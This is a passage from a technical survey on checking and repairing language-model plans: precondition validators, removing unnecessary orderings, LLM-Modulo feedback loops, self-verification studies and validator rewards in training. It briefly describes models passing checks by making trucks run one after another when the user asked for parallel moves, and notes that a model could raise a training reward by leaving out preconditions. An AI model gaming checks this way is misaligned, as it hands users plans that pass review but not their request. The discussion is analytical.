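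The gap between the columns is more interesting because acting should not have been harder. An agent could request the full task description, write a complete plan, and then carry it out one action at a time. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that, given enough turns, an agent working this way does at least as well as the planner it copies. Every successful plan in the study would have fitted within the turn limit, so the agents did worse because of how they worked.

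Impossible actions ended about two-thirds of the agents' attempts at solvable tasks and accounted for 84% of their failures. The agents checked the current state before only 7% of their actions, and never checked it in 58% of the attempts in which they took any action. The lack of checking can't fully explain the failures, because a model that plans ahead never sees the current state either. The researchers think the agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan.

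The strict penalty also contributed to the low scores. Many real systems would return an error and let the agent try something else. The study had only 40 solvable tasks and ran each combination once, so it could confirm only large differences. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the prompting methods was reliably better than asking directly.

In one of the agent designs, a second call to the same model reviewed each action before it was taken. The rate of impossible actions barely changed (66% of attempts with the reviewer, 67% without). But the reviewer's rejections used up turns, and 15% of attempts ran out of turns, compared with 0.6% without the reviewer. The reviewer had only the same information as the first call and couldn't check the state directly.

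The models also recognised impossible tasks in only 32 of 360 attempts. A validator can reject every plan a model suggests, but that doesn't prove that no plan would work. Proving that takes a program that can rule out every possible plan.

### Checking each action before it runs

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend putting a validator between the agent and the world, so that an impossible action produces an error message instead of an accident. Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, built such a validator for simulated household robots. It is about 250 lines of ordinary code and doesn't call a language model.

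The code tracks five things: where the robot has gone, what it has found, what it is holding, which containers it has opened, and what is switched on or placed where. These are some of its rules:

- To pick something up, the robot must have found an object and have an empty hand.
- To place something, it must be holding an object and have arrived at the right place.
- To open, close or switch something, it must have found that thing.
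- To put something in a container, it must have opened the container.

If a plan has the robot take a potato out of a closed fridge, the check blocks the action and gives the reason. The planner then rewrites that part of the plan.

The researchers added the check to several planners and ran them on 38 tasks with small open models. It blocked 206 actions that would have broken a rule. They also measured what share of the attempted steps the simulator accepted:

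| Planner | Change with the check | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the whole plan at once | +10.7 points | Yes |
| Reasons first, then writes the plan | +8.1 points | No |
| Breaks the task into parts | +4.1 points | No |
| SAGE, which already checks its plans | +1.6 points | No |

The simulator applies its own rules, so these gains don't just measure the check against itself. But the share of accepted steps can rise simply because the robot stops attempting bad ones, even if it gets no closer to finishing the task.

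The full SAGE system had 71% of its steps accepted, compared with 60% for a model that wrote the whole plan at once. SAGE had an advantage in this comparison because its memory contained example plans for the same tasks. Failures from broken preconditions fell from 4.5% to 0.27%. If those percentages are shares of all steps, the drop directly accounts for less than half of the 11-point difference, although one broken step can cause others to fail.

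A better way to test the check is to compare runs with and without it. Bui and colleagues did this on 305 tasks from Embodied Agent Interface, the household benchmark by Li and colleagues. With the check on, the share of plans that the simulator could carry out rose by just under 4 points for the two smaller models and fell slightly for the largest of the three. The share of plans that achieved the goal didn't change. This makes sense, since a robot can correctly open the fridge and take out a tomato when the user wanted a potato.

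The check also misses many invented objects. On a harder set of tasks, 53% of the steps in SAGE's plans named something that wasn't on the list of visible objects, compared with 55% for a planner without the check. Some of those objects may have been out of sight rather than invented. If a rule requires the robot to find an object before picking it up, a plan with a "find" step satisfies the rule even if the object doesn't exist.

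The check's main advantage is speed. On the kind of small computer used in robots, it took 0.008 milliseconds per plan, while the language model took several seconds. There is therefore little reason to skip the check when the rules are already available.

### Why extra dependencies pass

The model's plan for the service move has two extra dependencies, A→B and C→D, but the validator reports no errors. Validators usually take a sequence of steps as input, so they don't check the dependencies.

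Also checking the arrows for validity would not reveal the unnecessary ones. A partial order is valid if every sequence it permits is valid, and adding an arrow can only rule out sequences. A valid plan therefore stays valid however many arrows someone adds, provided they don't form a loop. The true graph for the service move permits five sequences, and the model's graph permits only one of them.

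Other checks, including those Wei proposes, have the same limitation. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had language models translate plans for a model checker, which can explore many possible sequences of events. But their translation includes a counter that takes the steps in the order listed, so the checker explores only that order.

### Removing one ordering at a time

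Since an extra dependency can't make a valid plan invalid, the way to find one is to take it out and see whether the plan still works:

1. List every ordering that the plan implies, which is its transitive closure.
2. Choose an ordering X→Y with no other step that has to come between X and Y.
3. Remove it and check every sequence that the plan now permits.
4. If all of them are valid, leave the ordering out. If any fails, put it back.
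5. Continue until there is nothing left to try.

An ordering that fails once doesn't need another test, because later removals only permit more sequences, and the sequence that failed will still be among them.

The closure of the model's plan for the service move orders all ten pairs of steps. Three of those orderings can go:

| Ordering removed | Sequences this adds | Valid? | Time for the move |
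|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | A, B, C, D, E (the original) | Yes | 100 minutes |
| C→D | A, B, D, C, E | Yes | 85 minutes |
| A→B | B, A, C, D, E and B, A, D, C, E | Yes | 65 minutes |
| A→C | B, C, A, D, E | Yes | 65 minutes |

Removing C→D lets the installation and the restore run together, which saves the installation's 15 minutes. Removing A→B lets the server set-up run during the backup, which saves the set-up's 20 minutes. Removing A→C saves nothing at first, because the restore takes longer than the installation and still has to wait for the backup. But if the installation took 40 minutes instead of 15, the whole move would take 80 minutes with A→C and 70 without it.

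Deleting A→C first would have no effect, because A→B and B→C would still make the installation wait for the backup. Step 2 therefore skips any pair that has another step between them.

Five of the seven remaining orderings fail the test:

| Ordering removed | A sequence this would permit | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A→D | B, D, A, C, E | There is no backup to restore. |
| B→D | A, D, B, C, E | There is no server to restore to. |
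| B→C | C, B, A, D, E | There is no server to install on. |
| C→E | A, B, D, E, C | The software is missing during the test. |
| D→E | A, B, C, E, D | The data is missing during the test. |

The last two, A→E and B→E, follow from these five. The result is exactly the true graph. It shows both of the model's extra dependencies and restores the missing arrow B→D, without anyone having to draw a reference graph first.

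### Why the direct arrows are not enough

If the test started from the six arrows the model drew, it would report C→D as necessary. Removing C→D leaves A→B, B→C, A→D, C→E and D→E, which permit the sequence A, D, B, C, E. That sequence is invalid because the restore starts before the server exists, so the test would put C→D back.

The plan fails because B→D is missing. The model never drew that arrow, and its other arrows only implied it. The closure lists B→D separately, so B→D remains when C→D is removed.

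A program that starts from the closure can still have this problem. Bäckström's published procedure removes any ordering whose loss leaves the plan valid. Read literally, it could first remove B→D, which looks redundant while B→C and C→D remain. It could then no longer remove C→D. Testing only pairs with no step between them prevents this.

### Checking every order without listing them

Five sequences are easy to check, but twenty steps with no constraints can run in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. A program can still find out whether all the permitted orders are valid without trying any of them.

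Bäckström gives the condition for ordinary planning languages. For every fact that a step needs, two things must hold:

- Some step that supplies the fact has to come earlier. The initial state counts as a step for this purpose.
- Any step that could destroy the fact has to come after the step that needs it, or else another step has to supply the fact again in time.

In the service move, the restore (D) needs a backup and a working server. Without C→D, A still supplies the backup and B still supplies the server before D, and no step removes the backup or breaks the server. The other steps pass the same check, so all the permitted sequences are valid.

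The second condition is easy to forget if you think of a dependency only as one step needing another's result. Suppose the installer erased the server's disk. The restore still wouldn't need anything from the installation, but the test at the end needs the restored data. Without C→D, the installation could run after the restore and wipe that data before the test. The program would therefore correctly keep C→D, but only if the rules state what the installer destroys as well as what it needs.

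### Which version of the problem is easy

How hard it is to relax a plan's ordering constraints depends on the result someone wants. Bäckström distinguishes *deordering*, which only removes orderings, from *reordering*, which can also add or reverse them.

| Aim | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Remove orderings until no more can go | Easy, if checking the plan is easy |
| Remove orderings so that as few as possible remain | NP-hard |
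| Change the orderings in any way so that as few as possible remain | NP-hard |

"Easy" means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of steps. For an *NP-hard* problem, nobody knows a method that guarantees this for every case. Bäckström also shows that even getting within a constant factor of the fewest orderings is probably not easy in this sense.

The first two aims can give different results, though they sound alike. Suppose a report needs sales figures and costs. One step fetches the sales figures, another fetches the costs, and a third downloads a file that contains both. The plan puts all three steps before writing the report. If the test first removes the report's dependency on the download, the report still needs the other two steps, so neither of those orderings can be removed. If the test removes those two orderings first, only the dependency on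 the download remains. No more orderings can be removed from either result, but the first has two and the second has one.

When dozens of steps supply overlapping sets of facts, finding the smallest combination is a hard problem called *minimum cover*. Bäckström uses it to prove that the second aim in the table is hard.

An ordering that survives the test is necessary only given what the test has already removed. When two steps supply the same fact, the plan needs at least one of the two dependencies, but neither is necessary by itself.

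In practice, such cases seem rare or harmless. *Optimal Partial-Order Plan Relaxation via MaxSAT* (Muise, Beck and McIlraith, 2016) translates the problem into logic. Some conditions must hold, for example that every precondition has a supplier, while each ordering in the plan adds a small penalty. A general-purpose solver then finds the valid plan with the lowest total penalty, and therefore the fewest orderings.

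The researchers compared these results with a simple, fast method from 1994. For each precondition, it finds the earliest step in the original list that could supply the fact, and keeps that step before the one that needs it. It then adds any orderings needed to stop other steps from destroying the fact, and drops the rest. The method isn't guaranteed to find the fewest possible orderings, but it did so in all 323 plans. The researchers had left out 18 sets of problems, including Blocksworld, whose plans allowed little freedom in the order of steps. They also couldn't process most plans of more than about 200 steps.

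### When an ordering has to be reversed

Removing orderings can't improve a plan that has two steps in the wrong order if those steps can't run at the same time. In Bäckström's car factory example, removing orderings alone left the assembly at 25 time units, but putting the top on before the wheels shortened it to 16.

Muise and colleagues found that reordering gave a looser plan than removal alone in 76 of 275 cases. The improvement was usually small, but in one airport problem it increased the number of permitted sequences by a factor of more than 10¹³. However, reordering may rule out the schedule that a team has already agreed on. Removal doesn't carry this risk, because a plan with fewer orderings still permits everything it did before.

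Two steps that can go in either order can't always happen at once. The 65-minute move assumes that the backup and the server set-up can overlap. If both needed the same technician, the move would take 85 minutes whichever went first. Bäckström uses a separate list of pairs of steps that must not overlap. To calculate how much time a false dependency adds, you need such a list as well as the rules.

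### Steps that have to move together

Testing single orderings can also miss a false dependency between two larger jobs. In the Blocksworld example from the start, the arm has to put block B on C and block E on F, and either job can come first. Suppose the plan moves B first, and the test removes the ordering between "stack B on C" and "pick up E". The plan would then allow the arm to pick up E while still holding B, which is impossible, so the test puts the ordering back.

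The rules require only that the arm finish one job before starting the other, not that B come first. *Block deordering* treats "pick up E, stack E on F" as a single unit that nothing may interrupt. Here "block" means a group of steps, not a toy block. The unit can then go before or after the other job, which removes the false dependency.

Islam and colleagues compared methods that group steps with the logic-based methods on 3,345 plans from 46 sets of problems. Grouping steps gave much more flexible plans, even though the logic-based methods guarantee the fewest orderings between individual steps. The grouping methods also always returned a valid plan, while the logic-based methods returned nothing for a substantial share of the plans.

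People can apply the same idea by hand. If an ordering between two jobs remains after the test, they can move all the steps of one job to the other side of the second job and run the new sequence through the validator. If the sequence passes, neither job depends on the other, although the two may still be unable to overlap.

Some planning systems break large tasks into smaller ones, and a valid plan must respect that breakdown as well as the preconditions. *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* (2026) extends deordering to these plans. On problems from a 2023 planning competition, the method significantly reduced the number of orderings and the length of the critical path.

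Muise and colleagues tested the method on plans from planning programs, most of which were plain sequences. Their results show that the method works, but not how many dependencies it would remove from a language model's plan. Such a plan may contain fewer dependencies than a full sequence implies, and more of them may be wrong in ways that matter.

### When the rules are wrong

Both tests can give wrong results if the rules are wrong. With the drafted rule that wrongly required software to be installed before the restore, the removal test still removes A→B and A→C but keeps C→D, so the move takes 70 minutes instead of 65.

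A missing precondition is more dangerous. If the rules leave out that the restore needs a working server, the test removes B→D as well. The model's original plan was slow, but it worked every time. The loosened plan lets the restore start as soon as the backup finishes, so it can fail if setting up the server takes longer than the backup.

Removing orderings requires more trust in the rules than validation does. If a rule is missing, a validator can pass a bad plan, but the removal test can make a good plan bad by removing an ordering it needs. Policies need particular care because they often have no physical effect that a precondition would capture. If the company requires a finished backup before anyone touches the new server, someone has to enter A→B as an ordering that the test cannot remove.

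Even when the original rules are right, translating them or the plan can introduce errors, as it did in *U-Define*. Ramani and colleagues asked GPT-5 to sort plans into valid and invalid ones. It was right 99.6% of the time when it judged the plans directly. When it instead translated each plan for the model checker, 6.9% of cases gave no usable result, and the result was right in 95.9% of the rest. Some of its translations passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do.

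Formal checking is still useful despite this, because an opinion gives no guarantee and nobody can inspect the rules behind it. But it is better to use rules that people have written or tested than ones that a model produces afresh for each plan. If a step can't be undone, it is also safer to keep the original order until someone has confirmed that the rules for that step are complete. For the service move, that might mean leaving the old server alone until the backup has finished, even though the test found no rule requiring the wait.

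## Repairing a plan with feedback

When a validator rejects a plan, the usual next step is to send the error back to the model that wrote it:

1. The model proposes a plan.
2. A checker looks for errors.
3. If it finds none, the loop ends and returns the plan.
4. Otherwise the model gets the error report and tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose the model proposes moving the booking service in this order: back up (A), restore (D), set up (B), install (C), test (E). The validator reports that the restore fails because the server isn't ready. The model moves the set-up ahead of the restore, and the new plan passes.

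A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a plan that breaks its rules. With a sound checker, every plan the loop accepts satisfies those rules, however poor the model is. The loop may still end without a plan if the model doesn't propose a good one before the rounds run out. The guarantee covers only the checker's rules. The model's original plan for the server move, with its two false dependencies, would pass in the first round, so the loop would not repair it.

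### The case for external checkers

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) named this design LLM-Modulo in *Position* and argued that language models need it because they can't plan or check plans alone. They thought a model must be recalling approximate plans instead of working them out, because it uses the same amount of computation on each token however hard the question is. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked.

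Kambhampati and colleagues doubted that a model could correct its own plans. Many researchers had hoped it could, since checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. Kambhampati and colleagues argued that this difference matters only for a system that computes its answers, and that there is no reason to expect a system that recalls them to be better at checking than at planning. But they thought models were very good at suggesting plans, and proposed having other programs judge them.

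In this design, several checkers examine each plan. Programs or simulators check the hard constraints, while a language model may judge style and preference. A controller combines the checkers' reports into the next prompt. People help write the rules and fill in missing requirements, but they don't take part in the repair loop, because a person who knows the answer can unintentionally steer the model towards it.

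In early experiments, VAL, a standard PDDL validator, returned errors to the model for up to 15 rounds. Success reached 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in package delivery. It reached only about 10% in Blocksworld with disguised names, because the model rarely proposed a plausible plan for the validator to accept.

*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) applied the design to 180 travel requests, such as a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for $1,400. The checkers covered the plan's format, common sense (such as not repeating restaurants) and hard constraints (such as the budget). The loop could run for up to ten rounds.

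| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0% | 4.4% |
| Loop with format checks only | 1.1% | not reported |
| Loop with hard constraints only | 1.6% | not reported |
| Loop with common-sense checks only | 2.8% | not reported |
| Loop with all checks | 5.0% | 20.6% |

The number of good plans from GPT-4 Turbo rose from 8 to 37. The three partial versions produced two, three and five good plans, too few to rank them reliably. Without the loop, GPT-4 Turbo's plans met 85% of the individual common-sense constraints, but only 26% of the plans met all of them. Many of the failing plans may therefore have needed only a few corrections to pass.

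The comparison is biased toward the loop, which was allowed up to ten attempts instead of one and enforced the same constraints that the benchmark used for scoring. Some of the gain may come from the extra attempts alone. With GPT-4 Turbo, the loop returned a plan for every request, but 79% of those plans still broke a constraint. A system like this should report whether the checkers accepted the plan or the loop reached its attempt limit.

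### What stronger models change

Corrêa and colleagues have since refuted the claim that language models can't plan. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested older models and found that success varied more between models than between prompting methods or agent designs, so using a better model may help more than improving the feedback loop.

A stronger model is more likely to propose a good plan, so the loop should succeed more often and in fewer rounds. The guarantee stays the same, because it comes from the checker. Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 115 of the 360 problems Corrêa and colleagues tested, and they needed a validator to separate the good plans from the bad.

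Kambhampati and colleagues conceded that a conventional planning program uses far less computing power on problems it can solve. The loop is more useful when parts of a problem don't fit a planning program's notation. In the travel requests, for example, each checker can test one kind of constraint without a complete formal description of the trip.

### Can a model check its own plan?

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of a sound program. They used 100 problems of each kind, with up to 15 rounds, and also ran a test with 25 attempts. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24.

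| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Blocksworld, disguised names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 checks its own answers | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Program reports only "wrong" | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Program reports the first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Program reports every error | not tested | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| 15 fresh attempts, program picks | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
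| 25 fresh attempts, program picks | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
| Most common of 15 answers | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

A sound program can't make the result worse than a single attempt, because it accepts any first answer that is right. GPT-4 could, and did in three of the four tasks, by rejecting a right answer and then replacing it with a wrong one. A separate test measured how often its verdicts were mistaken:

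| Task | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted | Right answers GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10% | 21% |
| Graph colouring | 7% | 96% |
| Blocksworld | 19% | 15% |
| Blocksworld, disguised names | 0.5% | 97% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 judged 72% of the colourings correctly. A checker that rejected every colouring would have scored 76%, because most of them were wrong.

GPT-4's reasons were also unreliable. Besides inventing connections in graph colouring, as described earlier, it made false claims about whether an action's preconditions held. In the Game of 24, it correctly calculated 82% of the right answers as 24 but marked only 79% of them as correct. A false objection could put a false dependency into the next plan, though the study scored only whether the answers worked.

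Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from having many attempts and a sound checker, and that the detail of the feedback matters little. Fresh attempts also need shorter prompts, because they don't include the history of failures. Three of the four tasks fit this conclusion, but Blocksworld doesn't. GPT-4 solved 87 Blocksworld problems when the checker named the first error, 60 when it reported only that the plan was wrong, and 68 when given 15 fresh attempts at each problem.

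The fresh attempts also show how much the loop depends on the model. If GPT-4 had a 40% chance of solving each Blocksworld problem on every attempt, 15 attempts would solve nearly all of them. The 15 attempts solved 68, so the model must have had little or no chance on many of the rest.

Newer models benefit from detailed feedback on a harder kind of task. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*, had models plan missions for groups of machines such as trucks, drones and robotic arms. A separate program then tried to work out movements that would carry out the plan. The table shows how often the final result met the user's request, over 140 runs per model and method:

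| When no workable movements were found | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5 | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run stopped. | 42% | 54% | 50% |
| The model learned only that there was an error. | 65% | 64% | 59% |
| The model learned which constraint failed and which tasks were involved. | 76% | 88% | 81% |

A failed mission could need a new route, a different machine or a different order, and a bare error message doesn't identify which. The study didn't test fresh attempts without feedback, so it doesn't show how much of the result in the middle row comes from trying again.

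### When self-checking works

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues got much better results from self-checking in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). In their prompt, they listed every action's preconditions and effects. They told the model to go through the plan one action at a time, check the preconditions and write down the new state, which is the same procedure a validator follows. The model could revise its plan up to ten times.

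On 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 49.8% to 89.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68% to 89.5%. Taking a majority vote among five reviews of each plan brought Gemini close to the score it reached with a real validator. The gains were smaller on harder problems. In a version of package delivery with up to eight packages, Gemini improved from 18.9% to 32.8%. The smaller Gemma 2 27B didn't improve in Blocksworld.

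These results are compatible with the earlier ones, since Blocksworld was also the only task in which GPT-4's self-checking helped. Whether a model can check its own plans seems to depend on the model, the task and the prompt. GPT-5's near-perfect verdicts in the test by Ramani and colleagues suggest that newer models are better at it.

A model's verdict still carries no guarantee, but where formal rules exist, a program can provide one with little effort. A formal checker can also fail to return a result, as it did for some of GPT-5's translated plans. Ramani and colleagues note that counting such cases as valid overstates a system's reliability, while counting them as invalid penalises it for plans it never judged. In a repair loop, treating these plans as valid would break the guarantee, and treating them as invalid would make the model try to fix errors that may not exist. Asking for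 a new translation is better.

### A checker trained on damaged plans

Plans made of tool calls rarely come with complete preconditions and effects, so a sound program can check only part of them. *GNNVerifier* instead learns from reference plans what a good plan looks like. It uses a graph neural network, and works as follows:

1. The system turns the plan into a graph. It describes each step by its tool, its wording and how well the two match. It describes each edge by whether the tools' types fit, how often one tool follows the other in the training plans, and whether other tools usually come between them.
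2. The network scores the whole plan. It also estimates the risk that each step uses the wrong tool and that each edge skips a necessary step.
3. If the overall score is too low, a language model receives the riskiest steps and edges, with up to three candidate tools for each.
4. The language model can replace a tool, insert a step or change nothing. It can make at most three edits.
5. The network scores the edited plan, and the system keeps it only if the score has gone up.

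To train the network, the researchers damaged correct plans in known places. They swapped a tool for a similar one, deleted steps and joined the two ends of the gap, or combined several steps into one. The types still matched in every damaged plan, so the network had to learn more than a type check.

They then sorted the errors in GPT-4o's plans into five types:

| Error type | Meaning |
|---|---|
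| Wrong tool | A step uses the wrong tool. |
| Missing tools | The plan leaves out one or more necessary steps. |
| Dependency error | An edge joins tools whose types don't fit. |
| Edge fail | The types fit, but the connection goes against the request. |
| Other | For example, an empty plan or a redundant tool. |

An extra dependency between two compatible tools would count as an edge fail. After correction, most types of error fell, with the clearest drops in wrong and missing tools. Type mismatches were already rare in some settings. They rose from two to three when GPT-4o planned everyday services by alternating between reasoning and acting, and there were none before or after correction when a planner built its plans from the tool graph.

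The next table compares the checkers on 500 test requests per collection. GPT-4o wrote each plan in one go and could revise it once. The figures are the share of plans with exactly the right tools and dependencies.

| Tasks | No checker | GPT-4o reviews its own plan | Program checks edges against the tool graph | GNNVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 34.2% | 31.2% | 34.8% | 43.8% |
| Multimedia | 49.6% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 58.6% |
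| Everyday services | 72.8% | 48.2% | 72.8% | 78.8% |
| UltraTool, a larger set of tools | 36.8% | 30.8% | 42.4% | 42.8% |

The program made no difference to the plans for everyday services, probably because their tool graph allows a link between every pair of tools, so the program had almost nothing to reject. On UltraTool, the program did about as well as the trained network, and slightly better on edge F1 (53.9 against 52.8).

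GPT-4o's review of its own plans hurt them most on everyday services. The F1 score for tools hardly changed (97.1 before, 96.9 after), but the F1 score for edges, the connections between tools, fell from 84.2 to 60.1. It is unclear from F1 alone whether the review mostly added false edges or dropped real ones.

The trained network can use patterns that no written rule covers, but it gives no guarantee, and it needs reference plans for each set of tools. It is also poor at fixing extra dependencies, because the language model can't delete them. If the network flagged A→B in the server move, the language model could only change a tool or insert another step between the backup and the set-up, and inserting a step would replace one false dependency with two. The network might not even flag A→B, because it counts common sequences in a plan's favor and none of the damaged plans it was trained on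 were made by only adding a dependency.

### How repair adds false dependencies

Dai and colleagues describe a mission for two trucks and a robotic arm. The trucks must drive to their destinations in parallel, arrive within 20 seconds and stay at least a metre apart. The arm then unloads them. In the model's first plan, the arm started unloading while the trucks were still on their way. A consistency check caught the missing dependency because the model had also written a formal rule that a truck must arrive before the arm unloads it.

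With that fixed, the trucks would still have collided where their direct routes crossed. The control program reported this, and the model sent one truck on a detour of about 37 metres, too far to cover in 20 seconds at one metre per second. After a second report, the model found two 20-metre routes that kept the trucks about seven metres apart and met the whole request.

Models sometimes responded to a collision report by making one truck wait for the other. The new plan passed the checks because it was safe and the machines could carry it out, but it no longer met the user's request to move the trucks in parallel. The task didn't require this wait, because a different route would also have prevented the collision.

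The researchers counted such plans as failures but don't report how many there were. In 128 of GPT-5's 140 runs with detailed feedback, the control program found workable movements, and in 123 of those the result also met the original request. So at most five of GPT-5's accepted plans in these runs had this problem, and none of the five came from the scene with the trucks.

A deadline will sometimes expose the change from parallel to sequential. At one metre per second, the two direct routes take about 14 seconds each, so doing them one after the other takes about 28 seconds and exceeds the 20-second limit. Without a deadline, a sequential plan can pass every check. The consistency check helps only if "in parallel" is among the rules, and the same model writes both the plan and the rules.

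The same thing could happen in the server move. Suppose the model's plan has every real dependency except B→D, so it allows the restore to start before the server exists. A checker that tests every permitted order reports the problem, and the model has two easy ways to fix it:

| Repair | Result of the check | Time for the move |
|---|---|---|
| Add the arrow B→D. | Passes | 65 minutes |
| Put all five steps in a single sequence. | Passes | 100 minutes |

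When a plan only has to pass the checker, putting all the steps in a single sequence is the safer guess, because a plan that permits fewer orders has fewer that can fail. Someone running the repair loop can compare the dependencies before and after each repair and check which rule or error report requires each new one. If the user asked for two jobs to run at the same time, the checker needs a separate rule for that. Once the checker accepts the plan, the user can apply the removal test from the previous section to look for unnecessary orderings.

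Limiting the repair to the faulty part of the plan also leaves less room for new errors. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) finds the first failing step with VAL and a step-by-step simulation, then generates a correction for that point. However, the cause may lie in an earlier step. In an example from *SDA-PLANNER* (Shen, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a robot can't pick up a tomato at step 7 because it has been holding a pan since step 3. The system traces the failure back to the pan and rebuilds only steps 2 to 8.

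To trace the cause of a failure, the system needs a graph of each action's preconditions and effects, which a language model may have drafted. If the graph contains a false precondition, the system will attribute the failure to the wrong step and build the false requirement into the new plan.

### Validator verdicts as a training reward

A validator can also help before anyone uses the model. During training, the model writes plans, the validator judges them, and the training method makes the successful ones more likely. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, tried this with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. It first learned from example plans, then wrote three plans for each problem and received these rewards from VAL's verdicts:

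| Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|
| The plan works. | +1.0 |
| Every action is possible, but the plan misses the goal. | +0.1 |
| The plan can't be read, or fails in some other way. | 0 |
| An action breaks a precondition. | −0.1 |

The method compares each plan's score with the average of the three. If the scores are 1.0, 0.1 and −0.1, the average is 0.33, so training makes the first plan more likely and the other two less likely. Oddly, an unreadable plan scores higher than a readable plan with an impossible action.

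The researchers trained the model on ten domains from the 2023 planning competition, then tested it on 1,000 new problems from those domains and 500 from two domains left out of training. The compact format leaves out time stamps and brackets.

| Training | Familiar domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| Example plans, three passes | 82.9% | 0% |
| Example plans in a compact format, three passes | 72.2% | 0% |
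| Compact format, one pass of examples and one of rewards | 78.1% | 0% |

On average, rewards worked better than more examples in the compact format, but not in the ordinary format, and a pass with rewards took about five times as long. The effect also varied widely between tasks. Compared with three passes of compact examples, rewards raised success from 4% to 92% in Blocksworld but lowered it from 62% to 14% in a task about parking cars.

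None of the gains carried over to the new domains. The models had learned something general, since their plans there were mostly readable and rarely broke a precondition. But the plans looped or wandered without reaching the goal. Models trained only on examples had the same problem, so the small reward for possible but useless plans probably wasn't the cause.

This result covers only one very small model, two new domains and single training runs, so it doesn't show that rewards from a validator can never teach general planning. Much larger models did plan from unfamiliar rules in Corrêa and colleagues' tests.

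Other recent projects use similar signals. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) combines VAL's feedback with training on step-by-step reasoning, and reports large improvements but not complete accuracy in every domain. In *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (2026), one symbolic checker filters the example plans and supplies the rewards for an eight-billion-parameter model. Once the plans are reliably correct, the training starts to favour shorter responses, but this doesn't by itself remove false dependencies.

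*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) trains a model to write PDDL for a planning program, without human-written examples. If the reward for such training depended only on whether the program found a plan, a model could increase its reward by leaving out preconditions. The reward should instead come from checking the plan against rules that the model didn't write.

Even with the right rules, a checker that judges only the sequence of actions rates the 65-minute server move and the 100-minute one as equally good. To train a model not to add false dependencies, a developer would have to ask it for the dependencies as well as the steps, and reduce the reward for each dependency that the removal test shows is unnecessary.

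## Correcting dependencies from success and failure in use

Validators and removal tests need a set of rules. Sometimes nobody has written any, and the only evidence is whether an attempt worked. In the server move, the company may not know whether the restore has to wait for the software, but it can try the restore without the software.

### What a single attempt can prove

Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, work out what each outcome proves about a step's preconditions. At first, any fact might be necessary. A success rules out every fact that was false at the time, because the step worked without it. A failure shows that the step needs at least one of the facts that were false, but not which one. Suppose the company tries the restore three times:

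| Attempt | Backup exists | Server ready | Software installed | Result | What the attempts prove so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Works | Nothing. Any of the three could be necessary. |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Fails | The restore needs the server, the software or both. |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Works | It doesn't need the software, so it needs the server. |

The examples still don't show whether the backup is necessary, because it existed every time. A cautious set of rules would keep it as a precondition, along with everything else that no success has ruled out. An optimistic set would keep only the server, which the failure proves necessary. Plans made with the cautious rules always work, but those rules may contain extra dependencies and make a solvable task look impossible. The optimistic rules never exclude a workable plan, but some plans made with them fail. Aineto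 and Scala prove that the two sets become the same with enough examples, provided the learner can see every relevant fact and the actions behave consistently.

Records of ordinary work mostly resemble the first attempt. People install the software before restoring the data and the move succeeds, so nobody learns whether the order mattered.

### A first graph from a small model

*Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) presents an agent called XENON that learns dependencies this way. In the video game Minecraft, players gather materials and turn them into tools and other items. An iron pickaxe, for example, requires three iron ingots, two sticks and a crafting table. XENON has to learn the requirements of 67 items. It can see what it is carrying, but the only feedback it gets from the game is whether each attempt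 succeeded.

People supplied plans for three of the items. For the rest, XENON starts with guesses from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model with about seven billion parameters. The model also guesses the requirements of any new item it mentions, which expanded the list to 75. Most of the guesses were wrong:

| Result | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Correct requirements, ignoring quantities | 23% |
| Correct requirements and quantities | 8% |
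| At least one unnecessary requirement | 57% |
| At least one missing requirement | 57% |
| The item doesn't exist in the game | 8% |
| The item depends on one that doesn't exist | 23% |

Since 77% of the lists were wrong, about 37% must have had both an extra requirement and a missing one. The two errors were equally common, so these figures show no bias towards extra dependencies.

A larger model could start with a better graph. In *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?* (Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier agent, DECKARD, used OpenAI's Codex to guess the requirements of 391 Minecraft items. Codex named the right ingredients for 66% and also got the quantities right for 55%, though on a different set of items. Even with these flawed guesses, DECKARD learned to make a stone pickaxe in 2.6 million game steps, compared with 32 million without them.

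### How XENON corrects its graph

XENON stores the graph outside the language model and changes it with ordinary code:

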